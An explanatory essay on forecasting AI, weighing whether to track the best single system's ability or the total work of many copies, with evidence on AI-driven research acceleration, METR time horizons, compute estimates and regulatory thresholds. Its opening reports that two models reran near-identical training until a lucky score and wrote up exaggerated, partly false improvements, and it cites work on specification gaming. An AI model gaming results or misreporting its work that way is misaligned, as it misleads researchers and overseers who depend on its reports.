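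Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% without counting how much it slowed training. Fable 5's brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one got a lucky score, and their write-ups made the results look better and more original than they were. Newer models that already knew the human method came closer but didn't match it, so having the idea isn't the only difficulty.

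The experiment covers one problem and a single attempt by each model, so it provides little direct evidence of what a thousand copies would do. The lucky scores are still a bad sign, because if a thousand copies each propose a useless method and measure it once, the best will score about three standard deviations above the average by chance. More copies would then produce more convincing false discoveries, and checking them would take chip time.

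Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar gap between carrying out research and directing it. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute, then had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

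AI does much better when there is a clear score to improve. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes an AI system that made one of the calculations in AlphaFold run over 15% faster than the best human-written version. An expert who had set the problem said the system used much the same strategy as the best people, but executed it better. The paper contrasts such gains with deeper contributions like Muon, a training method from original human research that cut the time to train a small language model by 21%. AI is starting to go beyond the first kind of gain. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, but Fable introduced new ideas.

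AI companies' internal results are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research.

Extra research labour from AI need not mean faster progress. Bloom and colleagues found that chips improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers working on them rose 18-fold, and AI research could be similar. AI might do a large share of a company's research yet only keep progress at its usual rate, because the remaining problems are harder.

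METR's estimate that AI has helped Anthropic make progress about twice as fast as in the past is the best evidence of a real acceleration. In the idea-production equation, doubling the speed of progress takes four times the research effort if λ is 0.5 and 2.7 times if it is 0.7. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would be enough in either case, but a 1.2-fold gain would be far too small.

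In other sciences, testing is often even slower and more expensive. In a paper Clark describes, Google DeepMind researchers expect physical resources and testing to limit AI scientists more than a lack of ideas. This would happen if thinking and testing were complements and only thinking became cheaper. AI can do some of the testing too. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, had a pass rate of 45% on 92 tasks in a mostly automated laboratory.

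### Where many copies helped

The evidence looks different in mathematics. Around 10,000 of OpenAI's agents produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. Genewein and colleagues also list an AI proof, formalized in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Experts had tried for years to solve both problems without success. Their other examples from 2026 include a project that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, and another that translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks.

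AI can have original ideas, since some of these proofs needed them. As in the experiments with teams of agents, the successful projects all have reliable tests that take few resources and don't require a laboratory or a large training run. For example, an attack on a computer either works or doesn't, and a translated program has to behave like the original.

Suppose an attempt at a proof costs $100 for thinking and $1 for checking. If more efficient models make the thinking 100 times cheaper, an attempt costs $2 instead of $101, and the same budget pays for about 50 times as many attempts. Suppose instead that testing a new training method costs $100 for thinking and $6,000 for chip time. The same efficiency gain lowers the cost of an attempt from $6,100 to $6,001, so the budget pays for less than 2% more attempts. The models are equally good in both cases, but having more of them helps much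 only with the proofs.

Better judgement could change this. If one training method in 100 works, and copies can choose candidates well enough that one in ten of those tested works, the same chips produce ten times as many discoveries. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied don't seem to have had this judgement, but models may be acquiring it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. So the more resources each test in a field takes, the more progress depends on how good each researcher is rather than on how many there are.

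AI research includes both kinds of work. Speeding up existing code is easy to score, and copies already do it well, but the possible gain is often limited. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no number of agents can make it more than twice as fast. New ways of training are slower and more expensive to test. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect progress to come in bursts, with AI quickly improving whatever is easy to measure and the rest taking longer.

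They also think that an acceleration is more likely to start in narrow fields like software and mathematics than in the skills that most of the economy needs. Many copies could then transform several areas of research within a few years while economic growth hardly changed. In medicine, for example, AI might propose thousands of promising drugs, but each would still have to go through trials in people.

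## Which quantity to track

A forecaster can track what the best AI system can do or how much work all AI systems do together. Each choice has a short argument for it, and people who disagree with it usually reject one particular premise.

The argument for watching the best system goes like this:

1. Some tasks defeat any number of weaker systems.
2. Once one system can do those tasks, its owner can soon run many copies, because the chips that trained it can also run it.
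3. Capability is therefore the scarce thing, and large effects follow soon after the first capable system.

The argument for watching the total has one more step:

1. AI's effect on the world depends on how much work it does altogether.
2. A group of systems can do things that none of its members can do.
3. Chips and electricity limit the total.
4. The amount of AI work is therefore the scarce thing, and it matters much less when one system first passes a test.

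Giansiracusa (2026) takes the civilization-level side in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, arguing that the frontier of AI is what a colony of models can accomplish together.

### Can numbers replace ability?

It is hard to prove that no number of weaker systems can do a task, because somebody could always try a larger number. In a July 2026 note on measuring ability, METR gives the example of AlphaCode, an early programming system that solved almost none of its test problems with one try, over 15% with 1,000 tries, and over 30% with a million.

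In the same figures, the last thousandfold increase in tries added only about 15 percentage points. If each further thousandfold increase added the same, reaching 60% would take a trillion tries. The argument for tracking capability can therefore rest on a weaker premise, that some tasks need more copies than the world can run.

Extra tries also help only if somebody can recognise a right answer. METR cites research by Brown and colleagues, who found that without an automatic check, the usual ways of choosing among answers stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task with no such check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Running more copies would have given the staff more designs to review. The premise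 is probably true of work that depends on judgement, and false of much mathematics and programming.

The claim that groups can exceed their members has a similar weakness. Companies do things that no single employee could, largely because employees know different things, whereas copies of one model mostly know the same things. In experiments, teams of agents have more often sped up work than improved it. But people who track the total don't need this claim. Most jobs in the economy are small enough for one worker or a small team, and a group only has to do more of these jobs than one member could.

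### How quickly copies follow

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that a million copies of an AGI would probably be available as soon as training ended, and that together they might be a superintelligence. A commenter objected that 1.2 million identical copies would forgo the gains from specialisation. For example, a model trained only on a large genetic database should predict DNA better than one of the same size trained on that database and all the code on GitHub. But specialised models have different weights, so an improvement to one does not improve them all. The objection gives owners a reason to want something better than identical copies, but the copies would still be available immediately.

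A more serious problem is that a system may need so much inference per task that the chips used to train it can run only a few copies. Defenders of the premise can reply that inference costs fall several-fold a year, so the shortage of copies should last months or a few years. Owners may also prefer to keep their chips on training instead of running copies of the current model, especially if they expect a much better one in six months.

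Electricity could limit the total for longer. OpenAI's chips in late 2025 could support about 15 workers at GPT-5's level per H100, so a billion such workers would need about 67 million H100s. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw 93 gigawatts, about a fifth of average American electricity use. If each worker needed 100 times as much computing per working day, a billion of them would need more than twice the electricity the world generates. If efficiency improved fourfold a year, it would take a little over three years to offset that hundredfold increase.

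The remaining premise is that effects depend on total work. But a single discovery can matter enormously however little work produced it, since someone only has to find a vaccine's recipe once. The usual reply is that discovery takes a lot of searching and a vaccine still needs trials and factories. This reply is weaker for harmful discoveries, because a person who releases a virus doesn't need anyone's approval. People who worry mainly about catastrophe therefore have more reason than people forecasting economic growth to watch the best system.

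### Many mediocre systems first?

Lukas Finnveden's *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* argues that AIs will be numerous before they are individually smart, because training a large model takes so many chips that its owner can then use those chips to run a huge number of copies.

Suppose a model has $p$ parameters and producing one token takes $kp$ FLOP. Learning from a token takes about three times as much. If the model trains on $m$ tokens per parameter, training takes $3kmp^2$ FLOP. Chips that finish this in $N$ seconds can then produce

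$$\frac{3kmp^2 / N}{kp} = \frac{3mp}{N}\ \text{tokens per second}.$$

As in Davidson's estimate, larger models therefore come with *more* tokens per second. Finnveden imagined a year of training on a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time, or 10²¹ FLOP per second. With $m$ at 20 and $k$ at 4, which allows for chips running at half their rated speed, the model has about 1.1 × 10¹³ parameters. The chips can then produce

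$$\frac{3 \times 20 \times 1.1 \times 10^{13}}{3 \times 10^{7}} \approx 22\ \text{million tokens per second}.$$

That is enough for nearly half a million streams of text at 50 tokens a second each. Finnveden meant the estimate as a rough lower bound, though older chips often lack the memory to run such large models.

Finnveden then compared AI tokens with seconds of human thought. If 10,000 people work at the leading AI companies, they supply at most 10,000 seconds of thought every second, so the chips produce 2,200 tokens for each second of human thought. People think at about eight tokens a second. AI could therefore contribute as much as all those people even if its average token were only about 1/275 as valuable as a human one. It would make up the difference by thinking for longer, splitting work into small parts, and generating many solutions to choose from. To a user, the result might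 seem to come from one brilliant system.

The argument assumes that models will keep needing far more examples than a child does. It also assumes, as Finnveden acknowledges in a footnote, that numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, people would do most AI research until AI finally "got it", and AI would then overtake them by a huge margin. Finnveden therefore rejects the first premise of the argument for capability, at least for AI research.

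In a later review of the post, a reader pointed out that extra inference can now improve a model's work, so the early systems might not look like many mediocre thinkers. Finnveden replied that a long chain of ordinary thoughts can still count as a lot of mediocre thinking. That is reasonable for his purpose, which was partly to ask whether people could supervise such systems. The extra inference matters more when counting copies, because if one expert answer takes 1,000 times the usual number of tokens, half a million streams amount to only 500 experts.

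### What an observer would see

If mediocre systems come first, AI use and revenue should grow for years before any system can do a whole expert job. Employers would give AI the routine parts of many jobs, and governments would have to respond to lost work before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* describes a similar path, the "turbocharged economy", in which AI becomes a much bigger political issue and people learn to manage autonomous agents by trial and error.

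If a capable but very expensive system came first, the early signs would be startling results at prices few customers could pay. A laboratory might announce a new drug design or a solution to a famous problem while employment and total AI use hardly changed. As the cost fell, the number of copies could rise a thousandfold within a few years. In an extreme case, the owner would use the first copies only for AI research. That would resemble what Forethought calls a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AGI arrives in a world much like our own and institutions have had little practice with powerful AI.

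The evidence from 2026 mostly fits the first order. AI systems worldwide were already doing the work of millions of people on the tasks they could handle. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Mathematics is an exception, since AI has solved math problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, while still failing at ordinary office work.

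### Indicators of what one system can do

METR's time horizon is the best-known indicator of a single system's ability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means the time the task usually takes a person. METR tests a model on many tasks and fits a curve. If $h$ is the horizon, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

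$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where $b$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when $t = h$. If $b$ is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long.

The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes people, not by how long an agent can keep running. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. The horizon also deliberately leaves out what many copies of an agent can do together. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems isn't a 1,000-hour task, because many people or copies could share the problems. In a long task, each step must depend on what happened before, as when finding a chain of faults in a complicated program.

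*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length, or horizon, was doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. A 40-hour horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months at the current pace, or 40 months at the pace METR measured for 2019 to 2025, when the horizon doubled every seven months.

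The exact values are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason for the uncertainty is that long tasks are expensive to time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

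*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 40-hour horizon into one of about 17 or 92 hours.

The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Extending an AI's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

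The biggest uncertainty is how well the tasks represent real work, which is usually messier and harder to grade. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizons implied by the companies' figures were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, while the METR-style horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap may come from requests that no system could satisfy. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no model could succeed 80% of the time. But even a gap a third as large would matter a great deal to a forecaster who reads "a working week" as "an employee's week".

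Benchmark indices, such as Epoch AI's capabilities index, combine many tests into one score. They also track an individual-level threshold. They are useful for ranking models, but it's harder to say what a ten-point gain means. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. A steady rise in an index could therefore hide a slowdown or a speed-up in real ability. Hong's result is a warning against relying on the rankings too, because the top two models on Epoch AI's index were among the six that fell short.

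### Indicators of the total

*Tokens served* measures how much text AI systems process. It is some evidence about a civilization-level threshold, but the amount of useful work done per token varies. On FrontierMath, for example, GPT-5.2 got about the same result as o4-mini with almost 90% fewer tokens. The count can also rise without any more useful work being done, if models ramble or repeatedly fail.

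The *chip stock* limits how many copies of an AI system can run. Analysts can estimate it from sales before the copies have any effect, which makes it a good early indicator. But AI companies use much of their stock for training and experiments, and better algorithms change how many copies each chip supports, so a forecaster needs to multiply the stock by recent measurements of work per chip.

*AI revenue* shows what customers will pay for, and public companies have to report it carefully. But revenue is quantity times price, so falling prices can hide most of the growth in the amount of AI work. Revenue also leaves out work that a company does for itself, including AI research, and most of what a secretive government might do.

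*Productivity statistics* come closest to measuring the effect of AI, since they compare a country's output with the labour and machines that produced it. They arrive late, officials often revise them, and AI's effect on them is still hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. They also leave out military power, surveillance and most of the value of free services. They are therefore good for confirming that AI has transformed the economy, but give little advance warning.

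### Ability at a price

METR's July 2026 note compares ways to score a model whose results depend on how much somebody spends on each attempt. It treats the AI's score, and a person's, as functions of spending. Imagine an AI and a person trying to speed up a program, with these results:

| Spending | AI's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30 | 0 |
| $100 | 45 | 20 |
| $500 | 52 | 45 |
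| $1,000 | 55 | 55 |
| $10,000 | 60 | 80 |

Most benchmarks report the *score at a fixed expenditure*. In this example, the AI scores 45 at $100. That score would be enough if spending more didn't raise it, but a buyer with $10,000 could get 60.

The *expenditure horizon* is the largest budget at which the AI does at least as well as a person with the same money. The horizon here is $1,000. This measure suits tasks where AI is better at quick, cheap attempts and people gain more from a long effort. If the AI were better at every budget, the horizon would have no finite value.

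The *expenditure at a fixed score* is the amount the AI must spend to reach a chosen score. The AI needs $100 to score 45, a fifth of the $500 a person needs. This comparison still works when AI outscores people at every budget. Expenditure at a fixed score is also the most useful of these measures for linking the two kinds of threshold. If next year's model reached 45 for $10, the same money would pay for ten times as much work of that quality, even if the best possible score hadn't changed.

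Measuring progress against a fixed standard can make it look like only costs are falling. METR cites a 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, which found that newer models improved mainly by doing more tasks and doing them more reliably, and less by becoming more efficient. This supports tracking capability as well, so a forecaster should record both the cost of meeting today's standard and whether models have reached a higher one.

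METR adds that costs should include everything an attempt uses, such as the computing for experiments. Raising reliability from 95% to 100% can also be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%, because an employer who can trust every answer no longer has to pay somebody to check them.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

Laws tend to use quantities that officials can check. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

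Neither training compute nor revenue measures how many copies of a model are running. A model just below the European compute threshold stays below it whether one copy is running or a billion, and it can gain ability from extra inference without more training. A developer's revenue may come from a few expensive copies or many cheap ones. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold and may consider how many users they have, the closest either law comes to measuring scale. Training compute still has a practical advantage because a developer knows it before release, when nobody can yet say how many copies customers will want.

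Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold based on a collective effect. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches it when AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI research by AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. The number, quality and coordination of AI copies all count, because the threshold measures what they achieve together.

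Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, but outsiders can't easily check. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up has an interval from about 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A threshold for a collective effect is much more useful if somebody outside the company can publish the measurements.

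### One question with both parts

A forecasting question can require ability and quantity together. Here is one version:

**Before 1 January 2033, will an AI system meet all of these conditions at the same time?**

- **Tasks:** An independent auditor gives it 500 pieces of paid remote work, drawn at random from at least 50 occupations and kept secret beforehand. Each takes a skilled person about one working day.
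- **Quality:** On at least 90% of the tasks, expert judges who don't know who did the work rate it as good as or better than the median professional's.
- **Cost:** The computing, including failed attempts, costs no more than $5 per task on average.
- **Copies:** A quarter of the AI chips installed worldwide could run at least a billion copies at once, with each copy finishing at least one such task a day.

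A system has to meet the conditions on both quality and number of copies, so neither a single brilliant copy nor a billion mediocre ones would pass. The auditor can estimate how many copies could run by measuring the chip time per task during the test and combining it with published estimates of the world's chips, so nobody has to wait for employers to adopt the system. By this method, a quarter of the chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could have supported about 50 million workers at GPT-5's level, a twentieth of the number required. GPT-5 also couldn't have met the condition on quality.

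The cost per task and the number of tasks also have to be plausible together. A billion tasks a day at $5 each would cost about $1.8 trillion a year, less than 2% of world output. At $500 each, the total would exceed world output.

Different purposes call for different conditions. Someone interested in adoption could require that a billion tasks be completed and paid for each day. The question doesn't test coordination, because every task is a separate day's work, but the auditor could test it by adding projects that would occupy 20 people for a month.

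Forecasters should also give a date for when AI will meet the task and quality conditions alone. Suppose two people both expect this by 2029, but one expects AI to meet all four conditions by 2030 and the other by 2036. They agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about how soon it will be cheap and plentiful.
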